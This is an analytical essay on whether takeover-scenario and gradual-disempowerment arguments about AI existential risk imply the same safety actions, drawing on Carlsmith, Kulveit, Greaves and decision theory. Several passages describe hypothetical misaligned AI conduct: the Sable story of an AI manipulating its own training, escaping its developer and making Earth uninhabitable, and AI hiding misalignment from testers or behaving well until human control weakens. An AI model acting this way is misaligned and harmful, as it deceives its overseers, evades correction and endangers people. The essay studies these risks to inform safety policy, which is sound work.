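# Do narrow-scenario and broad-disruption arguments about existential risk call for the same safety actions?

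## What are the two ways of framing an existential-risk argument?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who argue that a technology poses such a risk tend to do so in one of two ways. Some describe one catastrophe and defend each step that leads to it. Others argue that the technology will change so much of society at once that people may lose control of their future, or their ability to recover from shocks, without any decisive event. Most writing that compares the two approaches concerns artificial intelligence (AI). A reader who accepts both arguments must still decide whether they call for the same safety measures, in the same amounts.

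Two stories about the same decade show the contrast. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), computer scientist Boaz Barak asks how the next ten years or so might go very badly. He considers one ending from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI named Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and copies itself out of its developer's control. It then creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources, which it uses to become even more intelligent. Its robots and nanotechnology eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

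*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that could unfold over the same years without an escape or an attack. Firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers outcompete firms that keep people in charge. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to represent those citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion in favour of more automation. Output may rise sharply, and many people may live comfortably throughout. By the end, they can no longer steer the institutions they depend on, and nobody can identify when they lost that ability.

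### Does survival without control count?

Only the Sable story has to end in extinction, so whether the slow story counts as an existential risk depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the proposed definitions. She argues that defining it as extinction alone is too narrow, because this leaves out outcomes that worry analysts about as much, such as a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence or a world dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord therefore define existential catastrophe in terms of the destruction of humanity's potential.

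Greaves finds "potential" slippery. If it means the value of the best future still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow has destroyed nothing, since the best future remains possible. She prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Leaving out some refinements, an event C is an existential catastrophe if it permanently changes humanity's prospects so that

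E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is what it would be if C happened, and E_X(V) is what it would be if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. The number α is a large fraction; Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable. Suppose today's prospects are worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a comfortable future in which people have no say is worth 40. That future would mean a loss of 60 of the 100 units, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

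On this approach, losing control is catastrophic only to the extent that the future would be worse without it. Greaves allows that even a takeover by AI without feelings, together with human extinction, need not be catastrophic if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives.

Writers on AI differ on whether human disempowerment is itself an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assume in their model that losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic for humanity, though they call this assumption contestable. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes it a separate premise that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) counts durable disempowerment as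 existential, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Kulveit and colleagues hold that people who could no longer direct economic resources to their chosen ends would have lost an enormous part of their potential, even if living standards never fell below today's.

This disagreement matters more for the slow story. Someone who shares Barrett and Baum's assumption has as much reason as before to fear Sable, but far less reason to fear a comfortable decline. If humanity's potential includes the ability to choose its direction, as Kulveit and colleagues think, permanent loss of control can count as an existential catastrophe even when everyone survives.

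The word "event" also causes a difficulty. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which would exclude a slow decline by definition. Greaves discusses, but does not favour, an alternative definition that avoids this problem. It compares the expected value of the future at two dates, using objective chances, and counts a large enough drop as a catastrophe that occurred between them. A decline spread over thirty years can meet that test even if no single month of it would.

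### One chain or many routes

Arguments for existential risk also differ in logical shape. A conjunctive argument requires several conditions to hold together. The probability of the outcome is the product of the steps, each taken given the ones before it, and can never exceed the probability of the least likely condition:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A disjunctive argument requires only one of several conditions to hold, and its probability can never fall below that of the likeliest condition:

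P(A or B or C) ≥ the largest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

A catastrophe that requires six steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, has a probability of about 26%. If any one of six independent routes is enough to cause it, and each has only a 10% chance, the probability is about 47%. The second figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. If they all open or close together, the probability falls to 10%.

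EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive argument and Nate Soares's case as an example of a disjunctive one. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. They concern the state of the world, the technical work and the conduct of the laboratories. Saying that many routes lead to ruin is the same as saying that survival requires many things to go right, so an author can make either outcome look improbable by choosing which one to break into steps. Soares grants that his factors are correlated and that success on one can make up for failure on another, so the list is only partly disjunctive.

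Most detailed models mix the two shapes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes sudden catastrophe as a chain of six conditions. A superintelligent system must exist. It must either have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and it must quickly turn that knowledge into control. Its knowledge and control together must make it capable of catastrophe, and it must quickly misuse that capability. "Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks. The chain includes an "or", because the system can meet the knowledge condition in either of two ways. Barrett and Baum draw the same kind of structure as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how failures combine. Their catastrophe also requires six conditions to hold, but one of them, the creation of the first self-improving AI, can come about in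 several ways.

Slow scenarios don't fit either framing well. Kasirzadeh describes a world in 2040 where five groups of harm build up: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with a loss of trust, economic instability and the infringement of rights. No single harm brings society down, so the argument is not simply disjunctive, but it doesn't obviously need all five harms either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any three would be enough and that each has an independent 30% chance of becoming severe. The probability of collapse is then about 16%, compared with 83% if one harm sufficed and about 0.2% if all five were necessary. Kasirzadeh argues that such harms worsen one another, which would raise the 16% figure, but nobody has measured by how much.

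### Shape is not pace

This distinction is separate from the one between abrupt and gradual harm, and either kind of argument can describe either kind of harm. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the classic takeover story describes a sudden chain of events, while the story of slow decline has many causes and takes years.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, shows this with a menu of possibilities for how an AI gains its capabilities, how it gains autonomy, how many AIs there are, and so on. One combination is an AI that improves itself, escapes and attacks. Another is companies and governments voluntarily turning over one function after another until they depend on AI for every decision. A single disjunctive account thus includes both fast and slow catastrophes.

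Many routes can also lead to something abrupt. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the claim that AI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering as disjunctive, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Conversely, a gradual process can be a chain of steps. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, includes one with four steps, none of which has to happen suddenly: AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people therefore hand most decisions to it, humans lose control of the future, and the future is then probably bad for them.

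| | Abrupt harm | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| **One chain** | Carlsmith: six premises ending in a takeover by power-seeking AI, though not necessarily a very fast one. Luuk: six conditions, with the decisive steps taking weeks at most. | AI Impacts: people hand decisions to more competent AI until they have lost control. |
| **Many routes** | Soares: any of many failures can lead to ruin by misaligned AI. | Windows on Theory: a "hot mess" in which many lesser harms combine, with no single cause. |

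("Misaligned" describes an AI system that does not pursue what its developers or users intend; alignment is the work of making it do so.)

The columns are less distinct than the rows, because in each of these scenarios the catastrophe may be sudden even though the vulnerability took years to build. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on an extremely rapid rise in AI capabilities, so his takeover could unfold over a longer period than Luuk's. Kasirzadeh's harms accumulate slowly but end in collapse after a triggering event. Barak's example of a hot mess begins with job losses and public anger, leads to a security panic and a secret arms race, and ends with one great power tempted to strike first.

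In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as different risks, and treats whether the causes are linear or interact through feedback as a separate question. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear causes. For interacting causes, Chin recommends methods that analyse the whole system and rules that target the dependencies within it. If Chin is right, a regulator who knows only that a harm will be slow does not yet know which method to use.

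### Narrow scenarios, broad disruption and what they recommend

A narrow-scenario argument is a case that a specific catastrophe is likely enough to matter, usually made by defending each step that leads to it. A broad-disruption argument is a case that wide, interacting social changes could end in existential catastrophe, without relying on one particular event. Because the distinction depends on whether the case relies on a particular catastrophe, neither a row nor a column of the table is enough on its own to classify an argument. Soares's argument is a narrow-scenario one because the many routes he describes all lead to ruin by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues make a broad-disruption argument because their case, although set out as six linked claims, doesn't depend on any particular event.

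Each type of argument has a weakness. Sotala concedes that critics are right to object to scenarios with many very specific details, since any of those details might not happen. Broad arguments can avoid this objection by being too vague. The simplest one in the AI Impacts list is that AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The list also includes a counterexample: continuing to produce electricity has very large impacts compared with stopping, but nobody considers power companies an existential threat for that reason.

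A broad argument that explains how the damage would spread depends on further conditions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Voters, unions and social movements could push back, and Jedlička thinks that leaving them out makes the scenarios less plausible. The objection reveals an unstated condition, since the scenarios require resistance to fail as well as society to erode. Kulveit and colleagues do give a reason to expect that failure, which is that companies would use their economic power to weaken political and cultural resistance to them. The extra condition still needs defending, like any step in a takeover story.

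"Framing" here means the structure of an argument and the dangers it covers, not how campaigners present it to the public. The same argument can appear under many slogans without changing what it implies.

An argument implies a policy portfolio, which is a set of actions and the share of effort each should get. Effort includes money, skilled people and political attention, all of which are limited. The shares matter because two arguments can imply the same actions in different proportions. One might justify spending four-fifths of a research budget on alignment and the rest on protecting democratic institutions, while another might justify the reverse. An action can also help against one danger and worsen another. Barak gives an example on Windows on Theory, where he cautions that restricting the most capable AI models to governments and trusted parties may guard against misuse but also concentrates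 power in fewer hands.

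## Why expect the framing to make no difference to what should be done?

If a takeover by misaligned AI and a slow loss of human control are both real dangers, the arguments for them concern the same world, where people have the same actions open to them. Decision theory gives some support for inferring that two sound arguments must then lead to the same recommended portfolio of safety actions. How much support it gives depends on what counts as the same recommendation and on how much of the danger each argument covers.

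### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that the framing makes no difference has three versions, which differ in strength. Shared concern means both arguments show the risk to be serious. Shared approval means both arguments support the same actions. Shared ranking means both arguments support the same order of priority among the available actions.

Sharing a concern about AI does little to determine what should be done. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) sets out six arguments for making AI safety a priority, the broadest being that AGI will probably have a very large impact on the world. Ngo credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with pointing out that a large impact makes work on AI safety important only if people have feasible ways to improve the long-term effects. People may have had none during the industrial revolution, even if they foresaw in 1780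 that steam power would transform society.

People can support the same safety actions but disagree about which should come first. Suppose one committee is persuaded by the takeover argument and another by the argument from gradual disempowerment. Both want to fund alignment research and to train judges and legislators to oversee automated government. If each had money for only one of these, they might choose differently.

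A shared ranking would settle that choice. If the ranking includes doing nothing, both committees would also approve the same actions, since each would support exactly those ranked above doing nothing. But the ranking would not determine how much effort each action should get. The tenth million dollars spent on the top-ranked action may do far less good than the first, and when the money should move to the next action can differ between the two arguments.

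### The case from decision theory

The best reason to expect agreement is invariance, or extensionality, the principle of rational choice that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, list it among four main assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Theorists have questioned some of the others, but Tversky and Kahneman consider invariance so basic that most models assume it without stating it.

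Suppose two analysts list the same possible futures, give them the same probabilities and values, and agree on how each available action would change those probabilities. One analyst groups the futures by the catastrophe that ends them, and the other by the social changes that lead up to it. Invariance requires both analysts to choose the same action, because grouping the futures differently does not change what could happen.

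People often violate the principle. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

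Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In a study of lung cancer treatments described in their 1986 article, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the matching death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

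Most people who notice that they have chosen differently in the two versions want to correct the inconsistency, so these experiments don't count against invariance as a standard. They do suggest that a person's priorities might change with how AI risk is described, even when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as complete protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as protection that works half the time. If the same holds for existential risk, an action that eliminates one named scenario will look better than an action that reduces the total risk by just as much across many scenarios.

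Dealing with each danger separately can also produce a bad combination of choices. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In the first, they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, they could accept a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whether the player wins or loses. When other respondents saw the two combinations already added up, all 86 picked the better one.

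A government could make the same mistake by choosing the best responses to a takeover and to social disruption separately, then adopting both without asking how they interact. Tversky and Kahneman's remedy is to put every option into one standard form before comparing them. For existential risk, the obvious standard form is the total probability of existential catastrophe under each portfolio.

### Complete models and partial arguments

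Invariance applies to two descriptions of the same choice problem, but a sound argument for existential risk need not describe the whole problem. Every step of a takeover argument can be correct even if the argument leaves out what would happen to democracy without a takeover, much as a correct account of how smoking causes lung cancer can leave out heart disease. When two arguments cover different parts of the danger, both can be correct and still support different actions without violating invariance.

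A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is a = 10% and the chance of an existential catastrophe through broad disruption is b = 10%, and suppose the two are independent. The total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Action X halves the risk of takeover and affects nothing else, so the total risk falls to 14.5%. Action Z also halves the risk of takeover but raises the risk from disruption to 16%, so the total risk rises to 20.2%. Someone who looks only at takeover would rate X and Z equally, even though Z increases the total risk. Z does net harm whenever it raises the disruption risk above about 14.7%.

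Real actions may resemble Z. On Windows on Theory, Barak worries that restricting access to the best models, giving more control to a "good" AI, and reducing competition among AI companies could each concentrate power. Nobody knows whether any of these measures would do more harm than good. The example shows only that the takeover argument, even if it is sound, is not enough to settle that question.

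Two further actions show how rankings can differ even when neither action backfires. Action Y lowers the disruption risk from 10% to 5% and leaves the takeover risk at 10%. Action W lowers both risks from 10% to 7%.

| Action | Takeover risk | Disruption risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 19.0% |
| X | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Y | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Z | 5% | 16% | 20.2% |
| W | 7% | 7% | 13.5% |

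X and Z tie for first place on takeover alone, Y comes first on disruption alone, and W is the best action overall. If the four actions cost the same and a government can afford only one, it should choose W, even though both specialists would rank it below their favourite.

An argument that considers only takeover risk can still be enough for some decisions. If every option leaves disruption risk at the same level, the option that most reduces takeover risk also most reduces total risk. A laboratory choosing between two tests for deceptive behaviour can probably ignore how each test affects democracy, but a legislature deciding who may train advanced models has to consider both risks because its decision affects both.

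Even with a complete model, people can rank actions differently if they value the outcomes differently. Someone who does not regard comfortable disempowerment as an existential catastrophe will enter a lower number for b than Kulveit and colleagues would. The example also treats the two arguments as partial accounts of one world. Someone who regards them as rival views of the world has to choose what to do while unsure which view is right.

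Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a more general form of this accounting. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization in which AI plays a part, and let E be any of the three existential outcomes. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

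Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment. The two terms can be added because a future either contains the catastrophe or doesn't. The formula doesn't require the underlying causes to be independent.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that comparisons between interventions should consider the full risk. Blocking an essential step in one pathway can lower the risk from that pathway, but they warn against drawing conclusions about overall risk without also examining alternative routes and shared weaknesses. They also warn against judging an intervention by Q alone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and Q is 75%, so the catastrophe term is 5%, and gradual disempowerment adds another 5%. A new safeguard halves the chance of catastrophe to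 10%, but because it mostly prevents disasters from which society would have recovered, the catastrophe term falls only to 4%. Q drops to 60%, which makes society look less resilient, yet the total risk falls from 10% to 9%. If the safeguard also increased the chance of gradual disempowerment from 5% to 7%, the total risk would rise to 11%.

These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. Their formula identifies the quantities needed for a comparison, but nobody has measured them. So people have to choose between actions using partial arguments, and invariance does not guarantee that those arguments will agree.

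### How the shape of a risk affects what helps

Two arguments can give the same probability of catastrophe and still support different actions because the causes combine differently. If a catastrophe requires five conditions, each with a chance of just over 71% given the ones before it, its probability is about 18.5%. Halving the chance of any one condition halves the total, to about 9.2%, and preventing any one reduces it to zero. A planner can therefore look for the condition that is easiest to prevent or make less likely and devote nearly all their resources to it.

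With five independent routes, each with a 4% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is again about 18.5%. Closing one route completely lowers it only to 15.1%, whereas completely blocking one step in the chain would have removed all the risk. Halving the chance of each route lowers the total to 9.6%. The planner should therefore look for an action that weakens many routes at once, or spread the effort among several actions.

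The arithmetic for the chain assumes that the other conditions stay as likely as before, which may not be true. If a laboratory blocks one way for an AI to obtain computing power, the AI may find another, and the chance of that step will then fall by less than expected. Mixed models also complicate the choice. In the EA Forum page's example, a disaster happens if A and B are both true, or if C is true, so preventing A breaks the chain but does not prevent C.

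A catastrophe from any one AI project may require a chain of conditions, but many projects could each complete such a chain. Suppose an AGI project ends in catastrophe only if its system seeks power, the attempt to align it fails, it gains access to the outside world, and it is strong enough to win. If each condition has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, one project carries a risk of about 6%. If ten such projects go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is about 48%.

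Making the first project perfectly safe would lower that figure only to 44%. An alignment method that halves the chance of failure in all ten projects would lower it to 27%, and cutting the number of projects from ten to five would lower it to 28%. The example supports alignment methods that keep working on later systems and limits on how many organisations can build AGI. Real projects would share methods and mistakes, so their failures would tend to occur together and the total would be lower than 48%. Limiting the number of projects could also concentrate power, which might make it an action like Z.

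One objection to drawing priorities from the shape of an argument is that the shape is partly the author's choice, as Soares's list illustrates. The number of steps also means little by itself, since ten steps with a 99% chance each still give a total of about 90%. If the arguments differ only in how they divide up the same event, invariance applies, and the difference should not affect anyone's choice.

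The objection is right when a new framing only redescribes the same risk. The five routes above can be rewritten as a chain with two links: people build the technology, and at least one of the five routes then leads to catastrophe. Halving the probability of the second link halves the total risk, but no single action does this. A planner still has to weaken all five routes. What should be done depends on how much each available action changes each cause, and redescribing the risk doesn't alter that.

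However, takeover and disruption arguments rarely describe the same risk in different words. The Sable story depends on an AI that wants to escape, while Kulveit and colleagues' account depends on firms and states that no longer need human workers or taxpayers. Regrouping the causes in one account does not produce the other. We can also test whether a list of routes is more than a choice of wording. A risk is disjunctive only if each failure on the list would be enough for catastrophe even when everything else goes well, so showing that five things could go wrong does not establish that there are five routes.

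### Suspicious convergence

Even where the two kinds of argument seem to favour the same action, the agreement may deserve some suspicion. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* gives the example of Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is the best way to improve that too. Lewis thinks Eleanor should be surprised, because what is best for one purpose is usually not the best for another.

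Lewis asks the reader to picture a graph that plots each option's score for one purpose against its score for another. If the scores are unrelated, the best option for one purpose has a one in ten chance of being the best for the other when there are ten options, and a one in a hundred chance when there are a hundred. Usually the scores are correlated, but loosely. People who run fast also tend to throw far, for example, but the fastest runner is still unlikely to be the best thrower.

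Lewis gives two reasons why the best option on one measure is unlikely to be the best on another. First, at the top of any field, improving on one measure often means doing worse on another, as when an athlete trains for sprinting and neglects throwing. Second, even without such a trade-off, many runners are almost as fast as the fastest, and one of them probably throws better by chance. It is less surprising for one option to be best on both measures if there are few options, if the scores are closely related, or if a few options do far better than the rest.

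For AI, a shared ranking is therefore unlikely unless one of those conditions holds. Governments and laboratories can choose among many actions, including technical research, licensing, treaties, tax reform and support for courts. One action might be so much better than the alternatives that it ranks first under either argument, but someone would have to show this separately for each danger, not only for takeover.

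In many cases, bias is a more likely explanation. Lewis noticed that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, often met a major new consideration and then found new reasons to keep doing what they already did. He includes his own decision to stay in medicine among the doubtful cases. The warning sign is a belief that stays the same when the reasons for it have changed. For example, a researcher might spend ten years on alignment because of takeover scenarios, become convinced that gradual disempowerment is the larger danger, and conclude that alignment research is still the best response. That conclusion could be true, and Lewis stresses that a biased person may be right and that their arguments still need an answer.

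One way to check for the influence of prior commitment is to start from the new danger and search for the best response to it, instead of asking whether the response people already favoured would help. For groups of people, Lewis suggests looking at the order in which they met the ideas. If people who first worried about disempowerment rarely choose alignment as their top priority, while those who started with takeover scenarios nearly always do, prior commitment probably explains some of the difference.

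Lewis accepts more modest claims. He thinks the best action for one purpose will often be pretty good for a related one, and he expects people working on different causes to approve of most of each other's work. That makes shared approval much more plausible than shared ranking. But it depends on actions that do well against one danger generally doing well against the other, and action Z shows that a measure can do very well against one and make the other worse. Shared approval therefore also needs to be checked action by action.

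Agreement among several arguments also seems to make their shared conclusion more likely to be true. Ngo accepts that this is generally so, but thinks the quality of the arguments matters much more than their number, since one strong argument can outweigh any quantity of weak ones. Ngo treats the growing number of arguments for AI safety as weak evidence against their quality. When people in a field keep their conclusions but change their reasons, they may be defending what they already wanted to believe.

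A commenter objected that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in early discussions of AI safety but received less emphasis. Ngo replied that the remark concerned the field as a whole, and that some of the change might come from newcomers who disagreed with the original case and developed their own. In a later note on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo described three of the six arguments, together with the strong version of the argument from large impacts, as aspects of a single argument about humans becoming the second most intelligent species. Arguments that share a premise all fail if that premise is false, so counting them separately exaggerates their support.

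Ngo's six arguments all conclude that AI safety matters. Ngo compares them to the reasons someone might have given for worrying about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one, and credits the comparison to the researcher Beth Barnes. States might use the weapons deliberately or set them off by accident. A bomb might start a much larger chain reaction than its designers expected. The weapons might also destabilise politics within or between countries. Each of these worries would have justified concern, but they call for different precautions. Better locks and procedures help prevent accidents but do little about a deliberate attack. Checking for a runaway chain reaction requires calculations before the first test, and preventing an arms race requires an agreement between governments, preferably before anyone has built a bomb.

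## What actions does a narrow-scenario argument recommend?

A takeover argument that sets out its steps also shows where people could intervene. Carlsmith's 2021 argument about power-seeking AI is a good example because he gives each of its six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, starting from AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

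| Premise | Probability (2021) | Action that would break the link | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Slow or cap development | Governments, chip makers, leading AI companies |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Make risky systems less profitable and develop safer substitutes | Legislators, AI companies |
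| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to use | 40% | Alignment research | AI companies, research funders |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Test systems before release and monitor them afterwards | AI companies, regulators |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Limit AI access to critical systems and prepare an emergency response | Governments, operators of infrastructure |
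| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None | Nobody |

Carlsmith set aside the question of interventions, so the pairing of premises with actions is not his. The total follows from multiplying the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

He was not confident in this number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

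These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the first two are the most out of date. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose group writes detailed scenarios of AI development, gave a median estimate that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). If the first two premises are certain and the other four keep their 2021 values, Carlsmith's total rises to about 10%. In that case, technical difficulty and lack of demand also no longer offer much protection, so only a deliberate decision could prevent either of the first two premises from coming true.

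### Breaking the chain, link by link

A cap on development breaks the first link for as long as it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a cap by treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. People could still use today's AI.

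The second link is that there will be strong incentives to build AI that plans and understands power. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would not be, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the same work. A government could encourage that outcome by funding specialised systems and making developers of riskier ones liable for harm. Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses a proposal of this kind by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who would forgo systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in the essay, suspects that this would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes.

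Alignment research addresses the third link. That premise concerns less than full alignment, since a system only has to avoid seeking power in unintended ways in the situations it will actually meet. Developers can try to achieve this by shaping its objectives, limiting its capabilities or controlling its circumstances. The safe system must also be competitive. If it costs much more than a risky one or performs much worse, careful developers fall behind careless ones, and the premise may remain true even after somebody finds a method that works.

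Carlsmith expected ordinary testing before release to catch many dangerous systems, unless they deceived their testers. Kokotajlo treats such deception as the main difficulty. An AI that recognises its own misalignment could hide it until hiding no longer matters, so developers cannot simply test for the failure they most need to find. Monitoring after release faces a similar problem. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years and misbehave only after other events have weakened human control.

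Even $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of disempowering humanity. To do that, an AI would need resources, among which he lists computing power, money, automated factories and laboratories, weapons, human workers and political influence, along with the ability to act in secret. Owners of these resources can refuse to put an AI in charge of them, and governments can prepare to isolate or shut down a system that misbehaves. Carlsmith thought that alarming failures might also lead to product recalls, new laws or even global bans. Rapid progress would leave less time for all these responses.

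Nobody can do much about the sixth premise, which concerns how bad the outcome would be.

### Choosing among the links

Because the probabilities are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, here to about 2.6%. The choice between alignment research and testing, for example, therefore depends on how far each can lower its probability and what resources that takes. But an action that lowers several probabilities can reduce the total more than its effect on any one of them suggests. Suppose a slowdown gives researchers time to lower the third probability from 40% to 30%, regulators time to lower the fourth from 65% to 50%, and governments time to lower the fifth from 40% to 30%. The total falls to about 2.2%, a larger reduction than from halving one probability, even though the slowdown never stops anyone from building the technology.

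This helps explain why recent proposals emphasize slowing down so much. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith groups the tasks under three headings: safety progress, which lets people develop more capable AI safely; risk evaluation, which lets them judge how dangerous the next step is; and capability restraint, which lets them stop when it is too dangerous. Restraint allows time for the other two. In a later essay, he supports serious effort on restraint but rejects the view that researchers should all but abandon technical safety work to promote it.

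Most of the actions depend on a few organisations. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Carlsmith's model for domestic regulation is aviation, where an agency certifies aircraft without building any. An AI company would have to show a neutral body that its next system was safe before it could proceed. Of the main actions, only the limits on critical systems require much from organisations outside the AI industry, such as banks and power companies.

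A cap on computing power weakens as people learn to do more with less of it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading project pauses and a hidden project has a fraction f of its computing power, the hidden project catches up after

8 × log₂(1/f) months

That is a little over two years for a project with 10% of the leader's computing power, and about four and a half years for one with 1%. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress too, which would lengthen these times, but AI systems that do AI research could shorten them. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that anyone could do so for decades. A surveillance system that could find every secret research project would itself be frightening.

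### Do long chains understate the risk?

A standard objection to arguments like Carlsmith's is that breaking a catastrophe into many steps makes it look unlikely regardless of the facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes three ways it can happen. People may estimate the later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true, and so give them too low a probability. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra step lowers the overall probability. And the catastrophe might happen even if some of the premises are false.

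A small error of the first kind can change the total a lot. Someone might imagine a world in which safe systems are much harder to build than tempting, dangerous ones, and so raise the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 90% and the fifth from 40% to 70%. With the other 2021 figures unchanged, the total rises from about 5% to more than 12%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agrees that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5% but thinks the true figure is much higher. He multiplies an 85% chance that the technology arrives by then, a 95% chance that aligning it proves much harder than building it, and a 95% chance that catastrophe then follows, which gives about 77%. In a 2022 post on ruin scenarios, he put the chance of catastrophe within people's lifetimes above 90%.

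Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps is also risky, since a short argument can hide conditions that the catastrophe requires. To check his estimate, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and again as a case that things will turn out well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He accepts the third worry outright. His 5% is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise.

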